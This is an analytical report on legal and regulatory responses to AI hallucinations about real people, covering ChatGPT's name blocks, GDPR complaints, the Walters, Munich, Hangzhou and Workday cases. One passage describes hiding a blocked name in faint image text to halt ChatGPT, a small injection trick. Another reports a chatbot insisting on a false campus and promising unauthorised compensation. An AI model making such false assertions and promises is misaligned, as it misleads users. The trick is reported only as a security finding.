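In March 2023, ChatGPT was generating false claims that Brian Hood, an Australian mayor, had gone to prison for bribery. Hood was a whistleblower who had exposed corporate misconduct. He threatened to sue OpenAI for defamation and gave it 28 days to act. Ars Technica's *Certain names make ChatGPT grind to a halt, and we know why* (2024) reports that the dispute ended in April 2023, when OpenAI agreed to filter out the false statements. By mid-2023, ChatGPT stopped responding whenever Hood's name came up.

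The block attracted little attention until late November 2024, when users found that "David Mayer" had the same effect. 404 Media's *Not Just 'David Mayer'* listed the names of two law professors, Jonathan Turley and Jonathan Zittrain, and people on social media found two more, David Faber and Guido Scorza. Each name made ChatGPT display an error message and end the conversation. This happened even when a user asked it to read "reyam divad" from right to left, which suggests that the filter was checking the model's reply as well as the user's question.

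### What reporters knew and what they inferred

OpenAI has explained only one of the six blocks. It told The Guardian that one of its tools had "mistakenly flagged" David Mayer's name, and it lifted that block within days. The evidence for the others varies:

- **Hood** had threatened to sue, and the block appeared soon afterwards.
- **Turley** wrote in April 2023 that ChatGPT had invented a sexual harassment claim against him and cited a Washington Post article that did not exist. He told 404 Media that he had not sued and that OpenAI had never contacted him.
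- **Scorza**, an Italian data protection expert, had described online how to use European privacy law to make OpenAI delete his data.
- **Zittrain** had made no threat or request and did not know why his name was on the list.
- **Faber**'s block has no known explanation.

Ars Technica inferred that OpenAI probably blocked the names because of complaints about false answers. Techdirt's *The Curious Case Of ChatGPT’s Banned Names* objected that Ars Technica offered the same speculation as everyone else, under a headline that falsely claimed "we know why". Benj Edwards, who wrote the Ars Technica article, replied in the comments that the filter dated from the April 2023 settlement with Hood and existed to prevent false information about people. He added that OpenAI reads his articles and had not disputed this one.

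OpenAI's silence only weakly supports Edwards's explanation, and his reply was more confident than his article, which said only that the filter "possibly" first appeared in April 2023. The explanation is convincing for Hood and plausible for Turley and Scorza, but a guess for the other two. The blocks also don't match the lawsuits. Mark Walters, an American radio host, was suing OpenAI for defamation at the time, yet ChatGPT printed his name normally. 404 Media considered whether both professors might be blocked because the New York Times's copyright lawsuit cites their work, but the names of other writers cited in it caused no error.

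### A fix that stopped at ChatGPT

The blocks fail all three tests for telling a changed model from a surface fix. They did not change the model's weights. Willison (2024), in *Certain names make ChatGPT grind to a halt, and we know why*, notes that they affected only the consumer apps and not the API, through which other firms rent OpenAI's models. If a company had used the same model through the API to screen job applicants, the block would not have stopped it from repeating the bribery story about Hood, though this doesn't prove that the model would still have done so.

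The blocks also did not protect anyone who wasn't listed, such as the next person ChatGPT might falsely accuse, and they affected people who had never complained. A teacher with a pupil called David Mayer could not have used ChatGPT to sort a class list. The filter suppressed true statements too, so ChatGPT could not state that Hood was the whistleblower.

The filter also created a security problem. Riley Goodside, a prompt engineer at Scale AI, hid the name "David Mayer" in faint type inside a picture of a maths problem, and ChatGPT stopped when processing it. Ars Technica pointed out that a website owner might keep ChatGPT from reading a page by adding a blocked name to the text.

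Hood's case is evidence against the prediction that firms that train their own models will tend to retrain them after legal claims. His 28-day deadline probably mattered, because adding a name to a list is much quicker than retraining. Techdirt called hard-coded blocks perhaps the cheapest way to avoid nuisance threats, but doubted that OpenAI could keep adding names indefinitely.

### Complaints that demanded a correction

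Europe's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people a different kind of claim. It requires companies to keep personal data accurate and to take every reasonable step to correct or erase errors. A complainant doesn't have to show that anyone believed the false statement.

The privacy group noyb used this rule in a complaint against OpenAI in Austria in April 2024, after ChatGPT got an unnamed public figure's date of birth wrong. Max Schrems, noyb's founder, confirmed that he was the complainant, according to Fortune's *Meta archnemesis turns his attention to OpenAI hallucinations* (2024). OpenAI had told him it could not stop ChatGPT from generating the wrong date. According to noyb's *AI hallucinations* (2025), OpenAI offered only to block data on certain prompts. noyb objected that the false information would remain in the system, and that the GDPR covers data a company holds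 internally as well as data it shares.

That objection applies only if the model contains a false date. The model may instead have produced the date by guessing, as Kalai and colleagues expect models to do with birthdays that rarely appear in training data, in which case there is no specific stored date to erase.

noyb's second complaint was about a much more serious error. Arve Hjalmar Holmen, a Norwegian with no public role, asked ChatGPT who he was. It replied that he had murdered two of his sons, tried to kill the third and received a 21-year sentence. The story was false, but it correctly named his home town and gave him three sons. OpenAI answered his complaint with a template.

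noyb's *Complaint* (2025), filed in Norway on 20 March 2025, asked the regulator to fine OpenAI and to order it to delete the output and "fine-tune" its model so that it produced accurate results about Holmen. This is a rare example of a legal demand aimed directly at a model's weights. Even so, a model fine-tuned only on the facts about Holmen could still invent a crime for his neighbour.

Both complaints ended up with Ireland's Data Protection Commission because OpenAI has its European base in Dublin, although noyb had argued that the Dublin office mainly handled sales and had no real control over the model. noyb's *C078 OpenAI OpCo, LLC* still listed the Schrems complaint as pending 19 months after filing, and noyb's case page for Holmen listed his as pending after ten months.

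The Irish regulator settled a different complaint in 2025, from a person in the Netherlands who wanted to see the data OpenAI held about them. The Data Protection Commission's *Record of Amicable Resolution for the Purpose of EDPB Guidelines 06/2022* (2025) reports OpenAI's explanation that its training data is not indexed by person. OpenAI can search for a verified identifier such as an email address, but that search will miss other mentions of the same person. The company agreed to filter the complainant's verified data out of future training runs. This filter affects training, but removing someone's email address would do little to stop a model from inventing a story about them.

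Elsewhere in Europe, enforcement has had little lasting effect. Cross-Border Data Forum's *Generative AI and GDPR Enforcement in Europe* (2026) reports that in March 2026 the Court of Rome annulled a €15 million fine that Italy's regulator had imposed on OpenAI. The fine was the only final decision by any European data protection authority about ChatGPT's launch period. Italy's temporary ban on ChatGPT in 2023 led OpenAI to add a privacy notice, an age check and a way to opt out of training within weeks, but none of these changes made ChatGPT's answers about people more accurate.

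### What Canadian regulators obtained

Canada's federal privacy commissioner and three provincial regulators went further in *Joint Investigation of OpenAI OpCo, LLC* (2026), which examined GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, the models behind ChatGPT when the investigation began in 2023. According to the Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada's *Backgrounder*, they found that OpenAI had given users too little warning about errors, had until recently never assessed whether ChatGPT's statements about people were accurate, and had not given everyone an effective way to correct or delete their information.

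OpenAI argued that it already complied with the law in most respects, but it described several changes to its newer models and service.

| Problem | OpenAI's change | Where it applies |
|---|---|---|
| Too much personal information in training data | A tool masks details such as names and phone numbers | Training data, and so the weights of new models |
| Inaccurate answers about people | Web search, with links to sources | Outside the weights |
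| Requests for correction | Web search finds current public information | Outside the weights |
| Requests to remove details about public figures | A block on the specific detail | Output |

The change to training addresses privacy. A developer can train a model to follow a general rule, such as never giving out home addresses, without knowing where anyone lives. OpenAI told the regulators that GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 already withheld private or sensitive information 98% and 100% of the time, respectively, though it did not corroborate those figures. The remedies for false statements mostly operate outside the model, because correcting a false statement requires facts about a particular person, and a search can supply those more easily than retraining can.

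Masking might still improve accuracy somewhat. A model that had never seen Holmen's name beside his home town would have been less likely to produce such a believable story, although it could have produced a less convincing one.

The new output block is also more precise than the old one, because OpenAI can now suppress one detail about a public figure and let ChatGPT discuss the rest. This is close to what Schrems had asked for in 2024. The new block may have replaced the blocks on whole names, but OpenAI has not published a list of them, and it is unclear whether Hood's name still stops a chat in 2026. It is also unclear whether the new block protects people in applications built by OpenAI's API customers, which the investigation did not cover.

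The federal commissioner considers the complaint conditionally resolved, and OpenAI must report every quarter until it has met its remaining commitments. British Columbia and Alberta consider it unresolved because OpenAI trained its models on scraped data without the consent their laws require. OpenAI has retired GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 from ChatGPT, but it regularly replaces its models, so this is weak evidence of legal pressure.

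### Improvements without a legal order

By the time noyb filed Holmen's complaint, ChatGPT had stopped calling him a murderer. noyb attributes this to an update that made ChatGPT search the web when users asked about a person. OpenAI responded that the case concerned an earlier version and that it had since updated its models, according to the BBC's *Man files complaint after ChatGPT said he killed his children*.

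No regulator had ordered the update, and Holmen's complaint could not have caused it. Earlier complaints may have contributed, but OpenAI also had an obvious commercial reason to add search, since a chatbot is more useful if it can look up current news. The change probably protects far more people than the name blocks did. It works for anyone with reliable information online, including people who have never complained, and it lets ChatGPT keep answering. It may work less well for private individuals who don't appear in search results, and according to the Canadian regulators it helps only when search is active.

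noyb argues that the false data may remain in the model, and that Holmen cannot be certain it has gone unless OpenAI retrains the model completely. For Holmen's reputation, though, what ChatGPT shows other people matters more than what its weights contain.

### How warnings helped OpenAI defeat Mark Walters

Walters's lawsuit tested whether OpenAI had to pay for a false accusation at all. In May 2023 the journalist Frederick Riehl asked ChatGPT to summarise a lawsuit involving the Second Amendment Foundation, a gun rights group. After several failed attempts, ChatGPT produced a summary in which Walters was accused of embezzling the foundation's money. The real lawsuit contained no such claim. Riehl, who sat on the foundation's board, found the answer suspicious and confirmed within 90 minutes that it was false.

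On 19 May 2025 a Georgia court ruled for OpenAI without a trial. In *ChatGPT Defeats Defamation Lawsuit Over Hallucination*, the law professor Goldman (2025) sets out the court's three grounds, each of which was enough to defeat the claim.

The first was that a reasonable reader in Riehl's position would not have taken the answer as fact. OpenAI's court filing, available through Law360, quotes a line below the text box warning that ChatGPT "may produce inaccurate information about people, places, or facts". OpenAI's terms also required users to verify what they published. The conversation itself also contained more specific warnings. According to AEI, a Washington think tank, ChatGPT's replies stated that it could not open the link Riehl had supplied and had no information about the period when the lawsuit began.

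The second ground was that Walters had not shown fault. He offered no evidence of what a careful publisher would have done differently from OpenAI. He argued that OpenAI was negligent to release ChatGPT at all, knowing that it made things up, but the court replied that accepting this argument would amount to strict liability. As a public figure, he also had to show "actual malice", meaning that OpenAI knew the statement was false or recklessly disregarded whether it was true. OpenAI's expert testified that the company's efforts to reduce errors were "industry-leading", and Walters did not rebut this. The third ground was that Walters admitted he had suffered no actual damages.

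### What the ruling rewards

The easiest way for a firm to respond to *Walters* is to add warnings. Goldman observes that if disclaimers are enough to defeat a defamation claim, there is little point in bringing one. The specific warnings are more interesting because the model generated them itself. Training a model to recognise when it lacks the information to answer would make such warnings more reliable and might also prevent some false answers. In Riehl's conversation, ChatGPT gave these warnings but still invented a summary.

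The ruling on fault gives firms a reason to reduce errors and to keep evidence that they tried. Work on the model's training would count, but the court did not have to decide how much work was enough. Goldman points out that OpenAI largely sets the industry standard by which a court would judge it, and that smaller developers may struggle to meet that standard. A deployer sued over another company's model might need that company's testing records to make the same defence, so it would have a reason to ask for them.

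Other authorities may give warnings less weight. The Canadian regulators found that OpenAI's notices about errors were insufficient, and noyb argues that no disclaimer can remove the GDPR's duty of accuracy. In *One year on, what Walters v OpenAI tells us about AI hallucinations*, Tedone (2026) expects the Georgia court's reasoning to become harder to sustain as people come to trust AI answers without checking them.

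Tedone thinks a similar claim could fail in England too, but for a different reason. English law requires a statement to cause, or be likely to cause, serious harm to the claimant's reputation, and a statement rarely does that when its only reader disbelieves it. The outcome could be different if an employer read that an applicant like Holmen had murdered his children, believed it and turned him down. He would then have evidence of harm, and OpenAI would have to show that the warning below the text box should have stopped the employer from believing the answer.

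## Are the model's words the company's own? Courts in Munich and Hangzhou

Mark Walters lost his case partly because ChatGPT's warnings gave the reader reason to doubt its answer. Courts in China and Germany have since considered the more basic question of whether a model's words count as statements by the company that runs it. In a ruling reported in December 2025, the Hangzhou Internet Court refused to hold a company to a promise its chatbot had made. In May 2026, a court in Munich held that Google's AI search summaries are Google's own statements.

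Both companies built and ran their own AI, so if liability leads to changes in a model's weights, it should do so in cases like these.

### A publisher described as a scam

Two related publishing companies brought the German case before LG München I (2026), a regional court in Munich. One of them runs an online shop called Verlagshaus24. On 20 January 2026, someone searched Google for the shop's name and the German word for "scam", a word that Google's autocomplete suggested to people who typed the name. Google displayed an AI Overview above the results, a summary that its AI writes from the web pages it finds.

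The summary began by confirming that the shop was known for dubious business practices. It linked the publishers to unrelated companies, accused them of luring customers into subscriptions, and advised readers on how to respond. A search six days later produced a similar text. PPC Land, a marketing news site, notes that the first source cited in both was a law firm's article that did not mention the publishers.

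The publishers' lawyers complained by letter and email on 2 February. Google replied that it could not process complaints sent to that email address and referred the lawyers to an online form, which they then used. On 10 February the summary was still much the same, and on 24 February Google asked for more information. The publishers applied for an interim injunction, a court order made before a full trial, and the court granted most of it on 28 May.

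### Why the court treated the summary as Google's own

Germany's highest civil court, the Federal Court of Justice, had ruled that a search engine that merely helps people find other people's pages has to act only after it learns of an obvious violation. The Munich court refused to extend this protection to AI Overviews, for three reasons.

The first was the form of the text. Google's AI had answered the question with a "yes", arranged the material under headings found in none of the sources, and added its own recommendations. The court attributed the results to Google because Google had introduced this AI and only Google could influence the algorithms.

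The second reason, which the court stressed most, was that the summary contained claims found in no source. None of the linked pages connected the publishers with the other companies or accused them of frequently changing their names.

The third was that the publishers would otherwise have had nobody to sue, because the owners of the linked websites had never made the invented claims. If Google had to remove only obvious violations, a company could do nothing about a false statement that took some investigation to disprove.

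The court also rejected the practical argument for protecting search engines, that nobody could use the internet without them. It reasoned that ordinary links already make the web usable, so people can manage without an AI summary. Google argued at the hearing that liability would make AI in search impossible, but the court found that Google had offered no evidence of this.

These reasons apply more strongly to some summaries than to others. If Google's AI repeated only what its sources contained, the second reason would disappear and the third would be much weaker, because the injured company could sue the source. Google would then have a better argument for the old protection, so it has some legal reason to keep summaries close to their sources.

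### "Users can check"

Google argued that users know not to trust AI blindly and can follow the links to check a summary. The court accepted that users might be able to check, but held that a speaker remains liable for a false statement even if further research would disprove it. German press law similarly allows a newspaper to be held liable for a misleading front-page headline even if the article inside is accurate, because some people read only the front page.

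The court added that the summary made sense on its own and contained no sign that it might be unreliable, so users had no particular reason to check it. If everyone treated AI Overviews as unreliable and opened every link, the feature would lose much of the usefulness Google claimed for it.

The Munich ruling is much less favourable to warnings than the ruling in *Walters*, although ChatGPT had given explicit warnings and the AI Overview gave none. The court did not have to decide whether a prominent warning inside the summary would have protected Google, but its comments about headlines suggest that a small one would not.

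### What the publishers won and lost

The first publisher asked the court to ban ten claims and won on eight. The second asked for nine and won on seven. The table shows how the court treated some of these claims.

| Claim about the publishers | Basis for the claim | Result |
|---|---|---|
| They have links to certain disreputable companies | None in the linked pages | Banned as false |
| They are known for scams or dubious practices | Mainly the false links to other companies | Banned as an opinion resting on a false fact |
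| They keep demanding payment from customers who have paid | Possibly online reviews | Banned, because Google did not show it was true |
| They work with a debt collection agency | Not established either way | Not banned, because the publishers did not show it was false |
| They sell subscriptions and collect debts dubiously | Appears in neither summary | Not banned, because readers would have to infer it |

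The burden of proof decided several of these claims. When a factual statement seriously damages someone's reputation, German law requires the speaker to prove it true. The court did not consider working with a debt collector damaging enough for this rule to apply, so the publishers had to disprove the allegation and failed.

The third row is the most awkward for an AI company. Google submitted customer reviews that complained about poor service and paid subscriptions that never arrived. The court replied that anonymous reviews did not prove the claims, and that Google had made the claims its own by rewording them. It added that Google had not shown that it or its AI had checked them at all.

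Google could not rely much on free speech either. The court gave the AI's opinions less weight than a person's because they came from an algorithm and did not express anyone's conviction. It regarded AI search as mainly a commercial activity.

### Why the order favours blocking

Google faces a fine of up to €250,000 for each violation of the order, and its managers can be detained if it does not pay. The order applies beyond Germany. The publishers did not have to show that Google had been careless.

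The offending texts were gone by the time of the hearing. Google attributed this to a revision "by machine learning" and argued that there was no longer a danger of repetition. The court disagreed because Google had not ruled out that its algorithms would produce the same claims again and had not signed an undertaking to pay a penalty if they did.

Such an undertaking is a behavioural guarantee, because the company promises to pay if its system repeats the statement. In German law, this promise can remove the risk of repetition even if the company leaves the software as it is. Changing the software without making the promise did not remove that risk.

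This makes retraining an unattractive way to comply. If people search for the publisher 1,000 times a year and the AI repeats a banned claim once in 2,000 answers, the chance of at least one repetition in a year is about 39%. Retraining that makes repetitions ten times rarer would reduce the chance to about 5%, and Google would still risk a fine. Turning off AI summaries for searches that mention the publisher would reduce it to almost nothing.

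Blocking is also a smaller loss for Google here than blocking names in ChatGPT is for OpenAI, because a search without an AI Overview still returns the ordinary links. The order covers only the listed claims about these two publishers, as they appeared in the summaries, so Google can comply fully without making its AI more accurate about anyone else.

Enough complaints could make it worthwhile for Google to improve the model rather than block outputs. In a hypothetical case where each complaint costs Google €10,000 in staff time and legal fees, and a general improvement costs €20 million a year, the improvement would pay for itself once it prevented 2,000 complaints a year. With only a few dozen complaints, blocking would be far cheaper. One injunction is therefore unlikely to change the model, but many might.

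### What checking against sources would catch

The judgment's reasoning points towards a broader fix than the order requires. The court held that Google could check a summary by comparing it with the pages it was based on, without contacting their owners. It added that Google had not done so even after the publishers complained.

This amounts to a grounding check, which would have easily caught the worst error in Munich because the law firm's article did not name the publishers. It would apply to every company and every search, including those nobody had complained about, but it would not change the model's weights.

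A strict check would also remove a lot of accurate information. The Decoder's *Landmark German ruling declares Google's AI Overviews are Google's own words* (2026) reports an analysis by the AI start-up Oumi, which found that 91% of AI Overviews were correct with the Gemini 3 model, but that the linked sources did not support 56% of the correct ones. Out of 100 summaries, a check that rejected everything unsupported would therefore discard about 51 correct ones to stop at most 9 wrong ones.

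Google could reduce that loss by finding better sources for its correct answers, and Oumi's questions may not resemble searches about a company's reputation. Still, given these figures, Google might prefer to run a strict check only where a mistake could defame somebody.

The check also would not have prevented every claim that the court banned. A claim copied accurately from an angry review would pass, and Google would still have to prove it. The AI could reduce that risk by writing that some reviewers complain of unanswered letters, instead of asserting that the publisher ignores letters. A developer could train or instruct a model to attribute claims this way generally. The judgment does not settle whether such wording would have been enough.

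### What Google changed

The judgment records one visible change. Later searches for the shop and the word "scam" produced a summary that distinguished the shop from a dubious company mentioned in similar contexts.

That reads like a direct answer to the publishers' complaint, but it isn't clear how Google did it. "Machine learning" could refer to retraining the model or to the system that selects and ranks sources. The AI writes a new summary for each search, so it might also have found a recent page that explained the difference. The judgment contains no evidence on whether the AI became less likely to confuse other companies with each other.

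The new text appeared before the court decided the case, which suggests that the complaint mattered more than the ruling. Google may have corrected the summary because of the legal threat, or because a false summary is embarrassing for Google whether or not anyone sues.

Foo, reporting for Reuters on 12 June 2026, quoted a Google spokesperson who said that the company would appeal the judgment and that the case concerned "specific and narrow errors". The previous day, Google had told The Decoder that it invests heavily in the quality of AI Overviews and that the overwhelming majority are accurate. Neither statement mentioned a change to the model. The Decoder's *Google appeals ruling that made it directly liable* notes that Google didn't explain what separates these errors from AI Overviews in general. A narrow correction is reasonable if the errors are narrow, but if they come from the way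 the system combines pages, the same thing will happen to other companies.

### Other German courts

Four days after the Munich judgment, a Berlin court took nearly the opposite view of the same feature. In LG Berlin II's *Urteil vom 01.06.2026* (2026), a perfume company objected to Google's AI listing cheap imitations of its scents. The company argued that Google was itself using the company's trade marks, because Google had developed and trained the AI and decided how to present its answers.

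The court rejected this. It described the summaries as merely a new format for search results, and found that users understand the AI is summarising other people's content. It also found that Google has no decisive influence on the content of the summaries, which depends on what other people have published and which patterns the AI recognises in it.

The Decoder's *Berlin court rules Google's AI Overviews are just a new search format* argues that the contradiction between the Berlin and Munich rulings shows liability is far from settled. The rulings do conflict, because the Munich court relied partly on Google's sole influence over the algorithms, but the two courts applied different laws to different facts. Under the EU trade mark law at issue in Berlin, a company infringes only if it uses the mark in its own commercial communication, and the perfume company was not complaining about invented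 facts. The Berlin court's account of how the content arises doesn't describe hallucinations well, since nobody else had published the claim that the Munich publishers were connected with disreputable companies.

Vetrugno, in *Who Speaks When the Algorithm Speaks*, a post on an Oxford law blog, lists three more German decisions and finds that they all lead to the same place as Munich:

- In September 2025 a Frankfurt court accepted in principle that Google could be liable under competition law for a false AI Overview. PPC Land reports that the claimant, a surgeon, lost because the summary turned out not to be false.
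- Later that month a Hamburg court applied the law on personal reputation to a claim that a chatbot had invented.
- In May 2026 a higher court in Hamm based a similar liability on unfair competition law.

Vetrugno calls this convergence, but that seems too strong given the Berlin ruling. The Hamm case may prove the most important for ordinary deployers. According to DLA Piper's *The emerging common law of chatbots* (2026), a medical practice's website chatbot misled consumers, and the court refused to treat the chatbot as a third party. That ruling is close to *Moffatt*. The Hamm court allowed an appeal to the Federal Court of Justice, whose decision could guide all German courts.

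### A promise of 100,000 yuan

According to Zhejiang Fazhi Bao (2026), a Chinese legal newspaper, the Hangzhou case began on 29 June 2025, when a user asked a general-purpose chatbot about applying to a particular university and received false information about one of its campuses. When he objected, the chatbot insisted that the campus existed and offered to pay him 100,000 yuan (about $14,400) if it was wrong. After he showed it admissions information from the university's website, the chatbot admitted its mistake and suggested that he sue in the Hangzhou Internet Court.

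He sued for 9,999 yuan and lost. CTILS's *Chinese AI Service Provider Found Not Liable for Generating AI “Hallucinations”* (2026), written by lawyers at King & Wood Mallesons, dates the ruling to December 2025, while Liang, a director at the law firm Gowling WLG, gives January 2026. The ruling must date from December or earlier, because CTILS cites a notice of 29 December in which the court announced that the judgment had already taken effect. The judgment was still not public in February 2026, so these accounts of its reasoning are second-hand.

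The court gave several reasons why the promise did not bind the company. Under Chinese law an AI is not a legal person, so it cannot make a binding promise of its own. The chatbot also was not the company's agent, representative or messenger. The court left open the possibility that a company could bind itself through software, but found no evidence that this company had programmed the chatbot to offer compensation. It also held that a user could not reasonably rely on such a promise, because AI output is uncertain by nature.

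This finding may not protect an airline, because the court was considering a general-purpose chatbot and limited its finding to the circumstances of the case. Passengers have a much better reason to rely on a support bot that an airline presents as its official source on refunds. Moffatt also won without proving that the chatbot had made a binding promise, since his claim was for careless misinformation.

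### Reasonable care in Hangzhou

The user also argued that the false information itself had harmed him, so the court had to choose between fault and strict liability. It rejected strict product liability because it classified the chatbot as a service, which lacks the stable, inspectable quality of a manufactured product. Chambers' *Product Liability and Safety* (2026), a guide for lawyers, adds that the court thought providers could not properly foresee or control what their AI generates, and that the content does not normally pose a high risk.

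The company was therefore liable only if it had been careless. According to CTILS, the court set out three duties:

1. The company must review toxic, harmful and illegal content strictly.
2. It must warn users clearly that answers may be wrong, with more specific warnings for professional questions that affect people's safety or property.
3. It must use the industry's standard technical measures, so that the service is as reliable as the market average. Services such as healthcare or psychological counselling must meet a higher standard.

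Chinese regulations require companies to take effective measures to improve accuracy, but the court read this as a duty to make an effort, not to guarantee correct answers. The court considered it technically unrealistic to expect the company to check every answer.

The company passed this test because it had placed notices on the welcome page, in the user agreement and prominently in the app, completed the security assessments and filings that the state requires for its model, and given evidence of several layers of guardrails. The user had not shown any real harm. Sixth Tone's *AI Developer Not Liable for Hallucination Errors* reports that the court found the false information had not affected his later decisions.

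The evidence of care was only loosely related to the mistake. A filing about a model's security doesn't show whether the model can distinguish a real campus from an imaginary one. CTILS mentions no measured error rate for the chatbot or its competitors, although a court would seem to need such rates to decide whether a service was as reliable as the average.

The court's point about feasibility is also less convincing for this question than in general. A chatbot can't check every answer, but the university's website contained the correct information, and the chatbot conceded as soon as the user supplied it. A search before answering might well have prevented the dispute. The Munich court could expect more of Google because AI Overviews start from web pages and can always be checked against them.

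Standards may rise as practices change. Liang lists basing answers on retrieved documents as one of the reasonable technical safeguards that have helped Chinese companies defend against claims. If most chatbots start searching the web before answering factual questions, a company whose chatbot does not could fall below the market average.

### Which rule gives more reason to improve the model

The two rulings conflict less than their results suggest. The Munich publishers wanted Google to stop making false statements about them, while the Hangzhou user wanted money for an answer that had caused him no loss. The user could not have obtained the Munich order, because a false claim about a campus does not defame the person who asked about it. The publishers might have had a fair case under the Hangzhou standard if they could prove harm, because Google was still displaying similar claims eight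 days after they complained.

The rules still give companies different incentives.

| | Munich | Hangzhou |
|---|---|---|
| Is the output the company's own statement? | Yes | No, for the promise of compensation |
| Must the claimant prove carelessness? | No | Yes |
| Do warnings help the company? | The chance to check the sources did not | Yes, they are part of reasonable care |
| Does a record of precautions help? | Not if the statement is unlawful | Yes, it can defeat the claim |
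| What does a losing company face? | An order, with fines for repetition | Compensation for proven harm |

The Munich decision gives a company more reason to change what users see. Google could not defend itself by showing that most of its summaries were accurate, or that it had followed industry practice. A more accurate model would still help Google, because it would produce fewer unlawful statements and so lead to fewer complaints. But Google can comply with each order by removing particular claims, without improving the model. Most errors also defame nobody. A summary that gives the wrong opening hours for a museum, for example, would not lead to an order like this one.

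The Hangzhou ruling gives companies more reason to document their safeguards. Liang advises AI providers to keep a "litigation-ready compliance record", including incident logs and dated versions of the warnings that users saw. These records could help engineers find recurring faults, but their main legal use is as evidence. Once a company can show that it meets the standard, the law gives it no further reason to reduce errors.

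In principle, a standard based on the market average could still make the industry more accurate. Imagine three companies whose chatbots give wrong answers 4%, 6% and 11% of the time. The average is 7%, so only the third is at risk. If it improves to 6%, the average falls to about 5.3%, and now two companies are worse than average. Each improvement by the weakest company raises the standard for the others. But this works only if courts measure accuracy. If they look for guardrails and filings instead, companies will compete to have those.

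The Hangzhou court accepted this weaker pressure because it was concerned that strict liability would hinder innovation. That concern applies more to damages than to an order like Munich's, which costs a company little if it stops the statement promptly. A small company could still struggle with the legal fees.

Chinese courts have been stricter where a company had more control. Liang describes cases in which platforms let users upload images of the television character Ultraman to train models that then produced lookalikes. The courts found the platforms liable for contributing to copyright infringement. According to Liang, a company's duty rises with its control and commercial benefit. Filters and complaint systems count as reasonable controls in such cases, so the stricter duty may also lead companies mainly to add measures around the model.

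Utah's rule against blaming the AI wouldn't have settled either dispute, because it only removes a defence.

### Starbuck's claim against Google

A case in Delaware may reveal more about how a developer trained its model. Robby Starbuck, a conservative activist, sued Google in October 2025, alleging that its former chatbot, Bard, falsely accused him of sexual assault, linked him to a white supremacist and offered arguments for executing him. Claims Journal's *Google Ordered to Defend Conservative Activist Starbuck's AI Defamation Suit* (2026) reports that Judge Meghan Adams refused to dismiss the claim on 24 July 2026. She did not decide whether Google was liable or resolve the new questions that AI raises for defamation law.

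Starbuck claims that Google deliberately built a bias against him into the model, and that the chatbot generated text saying so. That text is weak evidence, since a chatbot that generates false reports of crimes could just as easily generate a false account of its own programming. Adams called the theory sensational but would not reject it before discovery, when each side must hand over relevant documents.

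If the case gets that far, Starbuck's lawyers could ask how Google trained Bard and how the company responded to complaints. The Munich publishers did not need that information, because the court did not require proof of fault. Requiring proof of fault makes it harder for claimants to win but gives them a reason to examine how the model was trained.

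## When the developer can be sued as well: Workday, ChatGPT and EU product liability

When Moffatt took Air Canada to the tribunal, nobody made a claim against the chatbot's developer. Job applicants in California are suing Workday, which makes hiring software, but not the employers that used it. Families of ChatGPT users are suing OpenAI over suicides and other deaths. From 9 December 2026, a revised EU directive will also let people injured by a defective AI product claim against the firm that made the model inside it. If models improve mainly when a firm that can change their weights is liable, these cases should lead to more retraining than *Moffatt* did.

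### How a software vendor became the employers' agent

Derek Mobley is a Black man over 40 who has anxiety and depression. From 2017, he applied for more than 100 jobs at companies that screened applicants through Workday's platform, and all of them rejected him. He submitted one application at 12:55 a.m. and received a rejection at 1:50 a.m., according to the *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Motion to Dismiss* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2024). Another job had the same requirements as the contract work he was already doing for Hewlett Packard. He sued Workday in February 2023. Chang notes in *Algorithm as Agent*, a Stanford Law Review essay, that the complaint named no employer.

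The US statutes that ban discrimination by employers define an employer to include "any agent" of one. Judge Rita Lin ruled in July 2024 that a vendor can be such an agent if employers give it work they would traditionally do themselves, such as rejecting applicants. Agency law fits this situation better than it fits a chatbot, which can't be an agent because it isn't a legal person. Workday is a company, so it can be the employers' agent whether it screens applicants with software or with staff.

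The control requirement is harder to meet. An agent must act under its principal's control, but employers can't inspect Workday's scoring rules. Chang replies that the law requires only that the principal have a right of control, even if it never uses that right. An employer can switch a feature off, overrule a recommendation or end the contract.

Lin also explained which vendors the theory leaves out. If an employer sorts applicants by date of birth in a spreadsheet and rejects everyone over 40, the spreadsheet's maker is not the employer's agent, because the spreadsheet takes no part in deciding whom to hire. The same goes for the company that delivers the rejection emails.

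Her best argument for applying the law to the vendor was a hypothetical she put to Workday's lawyer. Suppose a vendor knowingly sells a tool that rejects everyone who attended a historically Black college, and the employers who buy it have no idea. This is an extreme case of a buyer who can't verify what it is buying. The lawyer accepted that an employer would have to know what was happening to be accused of intentional discrimination. If the law covered only employers, it appeared that nobody would be liable.

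Lin dismissed Mobley's intentional discrimination claims because knowing that a tool has a bad effect doesn't amount to intending it. His disparate impact claims survived. These allege that a practice that looks neutral disproportionately excludes a protected group, and they don't require proof of intent. A vendor facing such claims gains nothing by staying ignorant of what its software does, whereas a Utah company might be able to plead that it didn't know about its bot's false statements.

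No court has yet found Workday liable. Hilbert writes in *Where Intention Goes, Responsibility Flows* (PNAS, 2026) that a company in this position "was held liable", but Lin assumed Mobley's allegations were true and decided only that the claim could go ahead.

### The case since 2024

In May 2025, the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting Preliminary Collective Certification* let other applicants over 40 join the age claim. Bloomberg Government's *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action* (2025) describes this as clearing a "low bar". Workday disclosed that its software had processed about 1.1 billion applications in the relevant period, so Chang thinks this could be the largest group of its kind. More than 15,000 people have joined.

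In June 2026 Lin also allowed claims under California's discrimination law. Workday had argued that it could be liable only if its customers were. According to *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday’s Motion*, a note by Maatman and other lawyers at Duane Morris, Lin disagreed because California law makes a vendor directly liable for what it does on an employer's behalf. In July she refused to let Workday immediately appeal her ruling on the federal age claims, as Law360's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc* records.

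On 10 November 2026, Workday asked Lin to stop the applicants from suing as a group. *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026), a report on the court filings by the small news site Bot Mutiny, sets out the company's arguments. Workday says that two companies built the three features at issue and trained them on different data, and that each customer decides whether to turn them on and how to configure them. It also points to the applicants' own statements, which report the same outcomes, rejection or silence, from the 112 employers that had enabled one of the features and from nearly 500 that had not.

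That is what one would expect if the AI made no difference, but the comparison is rough. Most applicants for most jobs get a rejection or hear nothing. If the AI cut older applicants' chance of an interview from 10% to 7%, the large majority would report the same experience either way. A proper test would compare interview rates by age, and Workday says the data handed over in the case contain no ages.

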